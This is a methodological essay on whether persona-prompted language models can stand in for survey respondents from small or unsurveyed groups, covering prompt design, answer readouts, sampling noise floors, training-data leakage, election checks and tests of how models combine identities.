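The analyst starts by writing a profile. If the survey reached members of the group, the analyst can copy each one's recorded attributes and get one simulated respondent for each real one. If it reached none, the analyst writes profiles with the attributes that define the group and draws the others (state, income, marital status) from a population table, makes them up or leaves them out.

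The question and its answer options follow. A complete prompt can be as short as this:

> You are a 74-year-old Black woman. You live in Ohio, you have a college degree and you do not believe in God. Should employers be allowed to leave abortion out of their staff's health insurance? A: Yes. B: No. Reply with one letter.

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer template than my short example. Besides the profile, the task and the answer format, it includes the survey's purpose, year and region, and any special circumstances that bear on the question. My example gives no year, so it doesn't specify whether the answer should describe opinion now or ten years ago.

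Most researchers ask each question in a separate call so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found this practice in 66 of 75 preprints. They also tested GPT-5.4 with profiles of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents and found that putting the whole questionnaire into a single call gave results at least as close to the real answers as separate calls did, for about $300 instead of $600.

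Finally, the analyst combines the answers. If the profiles represent rows of a population table, the analyst computes the group's estimate with the same weighted average as MRP, but takes each row's share from the language model instead of the regression. Persona prompting therefore has the same problem as MRP when counts are missing for a group, such as elderly Black atheists.

### Three ways to read the answer

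A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice is weighted towards the most likely token. The most common method treats each pick as one simulated person's answer. The analyst repeats the same prompt, or runs it once for each of many profiles, and counts the answer letters.

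The second readout takes the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of having the model pick one. It needs only one call, but the model must expose those probabilities.

The third readout is to ask the model for the whole distribution at once, for example "A: 30%, B: 40%, C: 30%". *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) averages the distributions produced by 30 simulated members of a group. Using more than 30 made little difference in the pilot study. This readout changes the model's task from answering as one person to, in effect, estimating how people like the one described would divide among the options.

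Suppose a model assigns 70% to "yes". Thirty separate calls at a temperature of 1 will usually give between 54% and 86% "yes", while reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters will give 70% directly. Asking the model for the distribution may give 70% or something quite different, since the model writes those percentages as text. The choice also changes how much the simulated people disagree, which is a separate test of the method.

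The letter probabilities can be badly wrong in models further trained to follow instructions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. Real groups almost never agree that much. The model often picked the group's most common answer, so it had some information about the group, but the probabilities didn't reflect how the group's answers were spread across the options. Repeated calls wouldn't help much here, because nearly all of them would return the same letter.

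### How the method began

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) popularized the approach. The researchers turned the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies into first-person descriptions and gave each one to GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Each description covered up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, party and ideology, and ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. The researchers added up the probabilities of the words that meant each candidate (such as "Trump" and "Donald") and counted a total over 50% as a vote for that candidate.

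Argyle and colleagues used the tetrachoric correlation to compare these simulated votes with the votes participants reported. This measure treats each yes-or-no answer as reflecting a position on an underlying continuous scale. A value of 1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none.

| Participants | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
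| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Black | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

These figures were impressive for a 2020 model, but a description that includes "strong Republican" nearly gives away the vote. Among independents, whose party label gives no hint of their vote, the simulated vote in 2020 matched the real one 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The other facts in the description did help. When the researchers removed both party and ideology, the remaining eight facts together still predicted the vote better than any single one. Even so, few survey questions have a predictor as strong as party is for voting.

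Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in real groups. They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and should be able to infer the described person's background from the model's text. The text should also follow naturally from the description and reproduce the associations found in human data. They set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across many groups and data sources.

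The criterion about associations between answers matters most for estimating a group's opinion. One study tested it by giving GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven questions and having it supply the twelfth. The associations were about as strong in the simulated data as in the real data. Passing for human is much weaker evidence. In another study by the same researchers, judges labelled 61.2% of GPT-3's word lists and 61.7% of people's lists as human, but a convincing list can still express a view that hardly anyone in the group holds.

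The paper proposes that fidelity should extend to combinations such as Black immigrants and female Republicans, but its vote results cover only groups defined by one attribute. GPT-3 matched the votes of 94 to 97% of Black participants, but probably so few of them were Republicans that it could have been wrong about many of those Republicans with little effect on the overall match rate.

### Why it might work for a group nobody surveyed, and why it might not

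A language model might be able to extrapolate to groups that surveys miss because its training text includes memoirs, sermons, forum arguments and journalism by and about many groups. A survey of 10,000 people may contain no elderly Black atheists, but some elderly Black atheists have written about leaving a church that their whole family attended. If such writing shows how age, race and atheism interact, a model could in principle reproduce that interaction. Argyle and colleagues assume something like this when they treat a model as a mixture of many distributions and use the right description of a group to select that group's distribution.

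But text about a group isn't a sample of the group. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) point out in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that people have unequal chances to publish their opinions, and that some opinions spread further than others. People who post often contribute more of the text. Outsiders write much of what exists about small groups, and people who write about their own atheism may hold stronger views on it than atheists who don't. Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody has counted how many of a training set's writers belong to each group.

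Li and colleagues also argue that training favours the most common answer. If a model scores a point whenever it matches a person whose view is unknown, its best strategy is to give the majority answer every time. In a group split 60 to 40, this matches 60% of people, whereas giving each answer in proportion to its share matches only 52%. I think this argument fits the later stages of training, where developers reward preferred responses, better than the first stage, where the model learns to predict the next token. In that stage, the model's penalty is smallest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, which are not the same as the shares of people who hold each view.

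A model can be accurate for a broad group but wrong about the smaller groups within it. Suppose a group consists of two equally large subgroups, with true support of 30% in one and 70% in the other. A model that gives 50% for both is exactly right about the whole group and 20 points wrong about each subgroup. Li and colleagues call accuracy at every level of detail "structural consistency", and they found that the models they tested on abortion and immigration questions lacked it. Lam and colleagues cite work in Singapore that found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

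The deeper problem is that plain persona prompting uses no data from the cell to correct the model's answer. In small-area estimation, even a few respondents pull the estimate toward their answers. When a cell has no respondents, an MRP analyst can at least state what the estimate assumes, but a persona estimate comes with no such statement, so readers have less to dispute.

### Why more simulated people don't reduce the bias

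In 2020, 41.2% of the election-study participants reported voting for Trump, and GPT-3's simulated figure was 47.2%. The profiles described these participants, so their own votes are the right comparison, even though the simulated figure is close to the national result. The table holds that 6-point bias constant and shows what an analyst would report with different numbers of simulated people, using the usual formula for the margin of error.

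| Simulated people | Margin of error (points) | Reported interval | Contains 41.2%? | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 37.4–57.0% | Yes | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 44.1–50.3% | No | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 46.2–48.2% | No | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 46.9–47.5% | No | 6.0 |

Simulating more people moves the estimate closer to the model's average answer, which is 6 points off, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. The analyst with 100 simulated people has the widest interval, and it is the only one that contains the right answer.

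Repeating the same prompt doesn't reproduce the variety of real people either. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from the demographics and values of European Social Survey participants. Repeated prompts produced only 12% as much variation as a profile leaves unexplained in real people.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much information a simulated answer contains. They used the human data to predict the typical answer for each profile. One real person's answer correlated 0.44 with that prediction, compared with 0.59 for answers simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for those by GPT-5-mini. A simulated answer is therefore a better guide to people with a given profile than one such person's answer. But the average of two people's answers should correlate about 0.57, and the average of thirty about 0.94.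 By this measure, a simulated respondent provides about as much information as two interviews, and repeating the prompt adds little. Even this estimate is generous, because correlation ignores any constant shift in the answers, and Suchecki and Florès found that each model shifted its answers by a different amount.

### What the wording and the attributes change

Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways of writing a persona. They combined three role formats (telling the model "you are" the person, asking it to think of such a person, or presenting the attributes as answers in an interview) with three ways of signalling identity (a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a plain description, or labelled categories). Five open-weight models wrote self-descriptions and short biographies for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.

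The prompt's format sometimes made a large difference. When the prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 99% of the self-descriptions were in a language other than English, but none were when the same description appeared in interview form. Using names also reduced this problem but introduced others. Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris.

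The survey test was smaller, with 100 Pew questions and 8 of the 15 groups. Lutz and colleagues measured how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution, so lower is better. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format lowered this distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the person explicitly, and made no difference when it used a name. Random answers scored 0.25. Two of the five models did worse than that, including Llama-3.3-70B, which gave near-certain answers. The choice of model and readout therefore mattered far more than the role format, although the interview format is an easy improvement to make.

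A more basic test is whether describing the person helps at all. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) put 31 questions from the World Values Survey to two small open-weight models. Each model answered once when given eight attributes of a real American respondent and once when given no description.

| Model | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
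|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing scored 27.3%, and neither model's overall change was statistically significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas often lowered accuracy on particular questions and for particular groups, with the largest changes in under-represented ones. Their results are a fair warning that the effect of personas is unstable, but weak evidence that personas systematically lower accuracy for small groups. Accuracy for the four farm owners rose by 6 points with Qwen and fell by 2 with Llama, and accuracy for Black respondents rose slightly with both models. The test also scored individual answers, and a method can get many of those wrong and still correctly estimate the share of a group that gives each answer.

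Other evidence on distributions is more favourable. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that personas consistently came closer to people's answer distributions than a model with no description, but were still weak at predicting individuals' answers. Lee and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. They measured total variation distance, the share of a group that would have to change answers for two distributions to match. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the distance was 16.9% with no description, 16.0% when the prompt named only the country and 15.1% when it named the group's defining attribute. On one of the two Pew surveys they also used, naming the attribute did slightly worse than naming the country.

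An analyst has so many choices that they could keep adjusting the prompt until the answer looked plausible. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of these choices: the model, the temperature, the amount of demographic detail and the method for reading answers off a scale. The order of the attributes can also matter. An unobserved cell has no real answers to show which version is best, so the analyst should settle these choices using other groups first.

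### Richer personas need real people

A persona can be a detailed biography instead of a list of attributes. The easiest way to write one is to have a language model invent the details. Lee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write varied personas for each group, and these did worse than only naming the group's attribute on four of five surveys. An invented biography adds no information that wasn't already in the model.

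Personas based on real people do better. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
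|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

(An earlier version is the source of the often-quoted figure of 85%, which, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, is a percentage of people's own consistency and not of correct answers.)

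Given only demographics, a strong 2026 model predicted individuals' answers barely more accurately than giving everyone the most common answer. Its group averages were also poor, differing from the real ones by 0.31 standard deviations on average, or about 15 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Adding interviews and survey answers halved this error. These figures are for the whole sample, not for small groups within it.

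Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, so the gain came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it. A random fifth of each transcript scored 67.1%, so the full two hours were not necessary. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also finds that transcripts generally improve predictions over demographics, but that interviews with an AI moderator help no more than a fixed list of questions. Lee and colleagues get a similar benefit from survey answers. Personas built from answers to 80% of the General Social Survey's questions predicted answers to the rest better than naming the attribute did, and the advantage was largest in small groups. Fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on real answers, can improve predictions further.

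All of these methods require a real person from the group. To build an interview-based persona of an elderly Black atheist, a researcher has to interview one, and could ask the survey question in the same two-hour interview. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids new fieldwork by using archived public interviews, but it still needs interviews with real group members, and people with public interviews on record are hardly typical of their groups. For an unobserved cell, the analyst can only build personas from demographic attributes or invented detail, the two kinds with the weakest results.

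Interviews are more useful for a group with few respondents. Given long interviews with thirty Black Republicans, a language model could simulate each person's answers to questions the interviewers didn't ask. This would cover more questions without adding people, so the estimate would still depend on which thirty had agreed to be interviewed.

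## Finding real answers to test against

To test a persona estimate for Black Republicans, researchers need real Black Republicans' answers to the same question. An ordinary survey includes only about thirty, which is too few to test any single estimate well, so researchers have to find more.

### Where more respondents come from

The most direct way to get real answers from a small group is to oversample it, which means interviewing more of its members than its share of the population calls for, then weighting them back down in national totals. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes a May 2026 survey of 12,574 adults that did this. Pew's own panel supplied 10,091 of them, and the other 2,483 came from oversamples of Jews, Muslims and Latter-day Saints in three other organisations' panels, which had already recorded their members' religion. The survey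 included 1,545 Jewish respondents and 525 Muslims.

The margin of error for Muslims was still 7.2 points, the same as for about 185 equally weighted interviews. Recorded religion also goes out of date, and Pew discarded 407 completed interviews with people who turned out to be ineligible.

Pew has also recruited extra Hispanic, Black and Asian adults into its panel (in 2019, 2022 and 2023), which helps later surveys for as long as those people stay. But oversampling a racial group enlarges its subgroups only in proportion, so doubling the number of Black adults would raise the number of Black Republicans from thirty to about sixty.

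Pooling existing surveys is cheaper because the interviews are already done. The Cooperative Election Study (CES), an academic survey of tens of thousands of Americans in election years, can supply hundreds of people from a group that has only a handful in an ordinary poll. Analysts can also combine several years of data if the question wording stayed the same, but the result averages over any change in opinion. Pooling waves of a panel adds fewer new people than the number of interviews suggests, because many respondents take part in more than one wave. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided 15 Pew surveys into two sets, 84% of the people in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

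A survey designed for one minority can reach far more of its members, but finding them can take a lot of screening. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Muslims Methodology* (2017) estimates that random dialling alone would have required screening about 100,000 people to recruit 1,000 Muslims. Pew instead used a database of more than 150,000 past interviews to work out where Muslims were likely to live. Asian Americans are easier to find, but Pew Research Center's *Diverse Cultures and Shared Experiences Shape Asian American Identities* still reports screening 36,469 adults over nearly seven months to get 7,006 interviews.

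The research organisation NORC spreads this cost over many surveys by keeping a standing panel of Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. According to NORC's *Amplify AAPI Mar 2026 Project Methods and Transparency Report* (2026), 1,228 of the 4,594 members it sampled completed a survey that March. After weighting, their answers were about as precise as 474 equally weighted interviews. A survey of one minority also leaves out everybody else, so testing whether a method beats the national average requires a second, national survey that asked the same questions.

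When a group appears on no list and is too rare to screen for, researchers can recruit through networks, starting with a few members who each invite others they know. Someone with twenty contacts in the group is more likely to be invited than someone with five, so the usual correction gives their answers a quarter of the weight. The correction relies on people reporting their contacts accurately, and it can't help with people who have none. Recruiting elderly Black atheists this way would find members of atheist groups but miss people who have never told anyone they are atheists.

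### Errors that are larger in some groups

Interviewing more members of a small group doesn't make the respondents typical of that group. In Pew's May survey, 90% of eligible members of its own panel responded, compared with 51 to 74% in the three panels that supplied the oversamples of Muslims and Jews.

False respondents are a bigger danger in opt-in panels, which people join themselves, often for rewards. Surveys of small groups sometimes depend on these panels. ISPU's *Appendix I. American Muslim Poll 2022 Methodology Report* (2022) lists 516 interviews from a non-probability panel and 77 from a randomly recruited one. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 opt-in respondents for Pew. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Seven per cent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with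 13% of those who said they were Hispanic. Mercer attributes the difference to insincere respondents falsely claiming to be Hispanic.

False claims of membership distort survey results most when the group is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents belong to a group, and 2% of the other 9,900 falsely say they do. The survey would record 298 members, 198 of whom don't belong. A language model that predicted the real group's answers perfectly would score badly against the answers of those 298 people. Trap questions such as the one about the space station removed most of the indiscriminate yes answers. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, because it mostly removed genuine members who didn't want to give their names.

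Offering a survey in more languages includes more people but can make their answers harder to compare. Pew offered its May 2026 survey only in English and Spanish, which excluded Muslims who speak neither. Connecticut Public's *5 things to know about a major new Pew poll of Asians* (2023) reports that Pew's large survey of Asian Americans used English and five other languages. But a translated question may not mean exactly the same thing as the original. A gap between Vietnamese and English speakers can therefore come partly from the wording, and a model that reads only the English version cannot reproduce that part.

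### The noise floor

Even with honest, typical respondents, a small sample can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose half of Black Republicans support a policy and a method predicts 50%. A sample of 30 will rarely split 15 to 15. The share of the sample that supports the policy has a standard error of 9.1 points, and the average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 ($\sqrt{2/\pi}$) times its standard error. The correct prediction will therefore miss the survey result by 7.3 points on average. This error, which even a perfect method would show, is called the noise floor.

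For a question with several options, Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the expected total variation distance between a perfect prediction and the answers of $n$ respondents as

$$\text{floor} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the true share choosing option $i$. With twenty respondents and four equally popular options, the floor is about 15 points.

This formula assumes that all answers have equal weight, which isn't true in real surveys. Splitting the cell in two avoids the problem. The analyst divides the thirty respondents at random into two halves of fifteen, calculates the weighted result in each, and measures the distance between them. Both halves estimate the same opinion, so the distance comes only from sampling noise. Here it averages 14.6 points, twice the floor. Each half has half as many people, which multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{2}$,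 and comparing two noisy results with each other instead of one with the truth multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$ again. The analyst therefore halves the distance to get a floor of 7.3 points. A single split is unreliable, so the figure should be an average over many splits and questions.

Some studies report a floor that is $\sqrt{2}$ times higher because they compare two groups of real respondents of the same size, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does. That floor is right for a simulator that outputs a sample of thirty people, but too lenient for one that gives a percentage directly.

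The table shows the average error an analyst would observe on an evenly split yes-or-no question, depending on how wrong the method really is.

| Real respondents in the cell | Perfect method | Method 3 points off | Method 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

A method that is 3 points off for every group would score 3.0 on a group with 1,000 respondents and 7.7 on one with thirty. Someone who compared those scores could easily conclude that the method fails on minorities. Researchers disagree about whether rare combinations are harder to simulate, partly because of this effect. A test on one small cell also establishes little, because a perfect method and one that is 3 points off get nearly the same score, as the first row shows.

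The obvious correction is to subtract the floor from the observed error, but this overcorrects. For the method that is 10 points off, 11.3 minus 7.3 leaves only 4.0. Absolute errors don't add, because sampling noise sometimes moves the survey result toward the prediction. Squared errors do add on average. If $q$ is the prediction and $y$ the share observed among $n$ respondents, then

$$\text{squared error of the method} \approx \text{average of}\left[(q-y)^2 - \frac{y(1-y)}{n-1}\right]$$

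In the example, subtracting the sampling variance of 83 from the average observed squared error of 183 leaves 100, and the square root gives the correct error of 10 points. The difference can be negative for a single cell, so the analyst should average over many cells or questions before taking the root. With weighted data, the analyst subtracts the survey's squared standard error instead.

Noise also makes real groups look more different than they are, so a simulator that got the differences right would seem to understate them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by keeping only the variation shared by two random halves of the respondents.

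### When the model has seen the answers

A language model can also match a survey because its training text included the results. Researchers call this leakage, and they can rarely rule it out for published data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 2022 CES results. The model's training data run to October 2023 and, according to the paper, may include summaries of that survey.

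Leakage matters more than usual here because published tables mostly show one attribute at a time. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that results for single attributes in Pew's surveys are public, while comparable tables for combined groups are not. So a model could recall figures for Republicans and for Black adults but not for Black Republicans. Good scores on the two broad groups would then be weak evidence of accuracy on the narrow one.

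Asking a model about a survey doesn't reliably show whether it has memorised the results. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, named the survey and question to three models and allowed them to answer "unknown". They declined in all 180 calls. When Doudkin required a best recollection, two of the models complied, with errors of 7.1 and 7.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 when the prompt didn't ask for recollection. The models evidently weren't copying a table, but they may have partly memorised one and adjusted its figures. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) treats near-exact figures for each country as the sign of memorisation, but a partly memorised table wouldn't produce such figures.

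It is better to test against answers the model can't have seen, and the first way to get them is to ask new questions. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), researchers submitted questions that a survey company put to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2 personas built from their attributes. On 52 single-answer questions, the simulated shares differed from the real ones by 14.5 points on average, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. No table of these answers existed beforehand, though some questions probably resembled older ones.

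In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions for a Baltimore survey in July 2026, before anyone had answered it. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, including their answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions that the 2026 survey would add. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.71, compared with only about 0.2 for two statistical predictions from the 2025 data. This is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat survey results from its training data, at least when it has hundreds of real answers per person to work from. However, the study compared broad groups, such as Black and white residents.

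Noise also limits such a test. The model's ranking of the questions by the gap between conservatives and liberals had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real respondents' ranking, but the rankings from two random halves of those respondents had a correlation of just 0.35 with each other. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that the model had almost no gap to predict.

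The second way is to use a survey conducted after the model's training data end. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the end dates that developers report, including 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Pew's survey of 4 to 17 May 2026 would be a fair test of GPT-6 Astra, provided the model couldn't search the web. Whether it would be fair for Claude Opus 5.5 depends on when Pew published the results. Telling a newer model to ignore what it has learned since a certain date doesn't work, according to *BioStudyBench*. Using a survey from after the training data end only ensures that the model didn't memorise that survey's results. Many opinions change slowly, so a model could still do well by recalling last year's results. The test should therefore check whether the model predicts this year's results better than last year's figures do.

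The third way is to calculate cross-tabulations that nobody has published. Doudkin did this with 2024 CES answers about 13 life events, such as marrying or visiting an emergency room, for three groups, each defined by four attributes. Simulated respondents missed the real shares by 7.65 points on average, even with the better of two ways of reading their answers. Asking the model directly for each group's percentages gave an average error of 7.47 points, and using the national figures for every group gave 7.00. On thirty further groups, simulated respondents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were also slightly less accurate than the national figures.

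This kind of test shows whether a model's answers reflect the group itself or only the national result, which the model may well have memorised. A test against national tables can't show that, because the national answer is correct there. Three groups and one list of events are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the finding goes against the interest of Doudkin, whose company has a commercial stake in simulated panels.

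### An election as an outside check

All these tests compare a model with a survey, and the survey may be wrong. Elections are one of the few cases where a model can be checked against an official result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table calibrated to the 2024 vote. They used an OpenAI model (GPT-6-sol) to estimate each persona's probability of voting for either party, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

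| | Simulated polls | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors are in the gap between two candidates, so an 8.3-point error is about 4 points on either candidate's share. By my arithmetic, about two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulated polls' larger Republican lean. Removing each method's average lean would leave typical errors of about 6.0 points for the simulated polls and 5.2 for the real ones. That remaining difference is weak evidence that real polls better captured how the states differed, because it comes from preliminary returns in 14 races on one day.

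Morris and Leff's test came from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so gains when simulated ones look bad. Verasight also advertises that polls using its data beat the averages in the 2026 House vote. An academic team, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), had trouble with that election too. In *Polling Without People*, they gave simulated voters biographies, memories of events and news to read, then used MRP to produce totals. They estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. One simulation leaned too far toward Republicans and the other far toward Democrats, so an analyst can't just subtract a known partisan bias.

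Even election results provide only vote totals, so Verasight had to compare its results for young voters and independents with another poll. Most survey questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to refuse abortion coverage, have no official count to check against, and the answers depend partly on how the question is worded. The best available standard for a value or attitude is a careful survey, so a test measures agreement with that survey. If the survey and the model's training text both under-represent the same people, the model's answers can match the survey's and both can be wrong.

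### The baselines a test should report

An error of 8 points means little by itself, because almost any method will come close to the noise floor on a question where all groups think alike. A test should also score at least four simple baselines on the same cells. Suppose 55% of all adults, 70% of Black adults and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the held-out cell is Black Republicans.

| Baseline | Prediction | What a method needs to know to beat it |
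|---|---|---|
| Population average | 55% | Something about the group |
| Nearest larger group (here Republicans) | 30% | How Black Republicans differ from other Republicans |
| Additive combination of real results | 70 + 30 − 55 = 45% | Something beyond the separate effects of race and party |
| MRP fitted without the cell | Depends on the model | Something that the survey's other respondents don't reveal |

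The analyst has to choose the nearest larger group before looking at the cell's answers, or report both candidate groups. For the additive combination, the analyst applies the same sum to each answer option, sets any negative share to zero, and rescales the rest to total 100%. For a third attribute, the analyst adds that group's share and subtracts the population's share once more. The inputs are all real survey results, since adding up a language model's own estimates for Black adults and Republicans would test something else.

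Each baseline must also exclude the cell's own respondents, because otherwise it is partly calculated from the answers it is meant to predict. Thirty Black Republicans hardly affect the average for all Republicans, but elderly Black atheists could be a large part of a survey's Black atheists.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos argue that simulated respondents should be tested against MRP because it is the standard method for small cells. The comparison is fair even when the survey answers are noisy, because sampling noise adds the same amount to every method's expected squared error. The better method will still have the lower error on average, though it may take many cells to see the difference. Simulated respondents could match MRP and still be inaccurate, since MRP did poorly on many of Buttice and Highton's questions. The test should therefore report each method's error in points, corrected for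 sampling noise, as well as which method did better.

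## Testing whether a model combines several identities

In the example above, adding real results for Black adults and Republicans gave a prediction of 45% for Black Republicans. A language model told that someone is Black and Republican should also be able to use both facts. If it ignored the word "Black", it would answer 30%, the same as for any Republican, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from that figure alone.

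Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested for this with 15 surveys of Pew's panel from 2017 to 2021. They grouped respondents into cells by one, two or three attributes and calculated the real answers of every cell with at least 20 respondents, up to 1,791 cells per question. They gave a language model each cell's description and had it divide 1,000 hypothetical members among the answer options. They tested eight models, but most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The two newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions from only two of the surveys, and both already have stronger successors.

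### How real groups combine

The test needs a measure of how a group differs from everyone else. If $p_g$ is a group's real distribution of answers and $p_{\text{pop}}$ the population's, the group's shift is

$$s_g = p_g - p_{\text{pop}}$$

When asked how much they worried about paying bills, 34% of the population answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12%, 43% and 45%. These differ from the population's shares by −22, +3 and +19 points, which gives a total variation distance of 22%.

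If opinion is additive, the shift of Black Republicans equals the shift of Black adults plus the shift of Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this for every pair of attributes with at least 100 respondents. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two shifts in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, to check whether the pair's real shift was closer in direction to the sum or to the shift of the better-fitting single attribute.

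The sum won 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons, close to the 49.3% it won in simulated groups that were perfectly additive and had the same numbers of respondents. It lost about half the time even in those simulated groups because it was compared with the better of two rivals, chosen after the fact, and sampling noise often helps one of them. The results were also close in cells with at least 200 respondents (47.8% for real groups and 52.5% for simulated ones).

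They also estimated how much weight each single shift needs to reproduce the pair's shift. Perfect additivity would make both weights 1, and the median was 0.95 for each. Pairs were also no further from the population than the sum of the single shifts predicted. MAIHDA studies find high additive shares in health research, and these results extend that finding to opinions.

Real groups still become more distinctive with each added attribute, because each one tends to shift them further from the average. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance from the population was 2.5 times as large with three attributes as with one, which means the distance itself was about 60% larger.

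The additivity result covers only pairs of attributes with at least 100 respondents in a single survey. This excludes Black Republicans, at roughly thirty per survey, and most of the other cells anyone would want to simulate. The medians could also hide a few exceptional cells, like the additive shares in MAIHDA studies. Finally, the result doesn't measure interactions among three attributes, which an ordinary MRP model leaves out.

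### Looking for dropped attributes in a model's errors

For the models, Rennard and Xypolopoulos worked mainly with errors. If $\hat p_g$ is the simulated distribution for a group, the error is

$$e_g = \hat p_g - p_g$$

If a model distorts each identity in its own way, its error for a pair of identities should show which ones it used. A model that uses both should make both errors, while a model that ignores one should make the same error for the pair as it does for the other identity alone.

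Suppose that, on a question with three options, a model's error is (+10, −10, 0) points when the prompt mentions only "Black" and (0, −10, +10) when it mentions only "Republican". The sum of these errors is (+10, −20, +10). If the error for "Black Republican" is (+1, −9, +8), its cosine similarity is 0.91 with the sum, 0.59 with the "Black" error and 0.99 with the "Republican" error, so it is most similar to the error for "Republican" alone.

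One attribute's error fit better than the sum in 78.4% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, and in 75.3 to 81.2% across all eight models. As with the real groups, these percentages mean little unless we know what a perfect model would score. So Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial pairs from GPT-4o-mini's own single-attribute errors. The pair's error was the sum of the two errors in one set and the larger of the two in the other. They gave both sets the random variation measured across four runs of the same survey. The table shows how often the sum fit better, with the corresponding results for three attributes.

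| | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cells where errors add | 59.7% | 67.2% |
| Artificial cells where one error remains | 15.7% | 6.6% |
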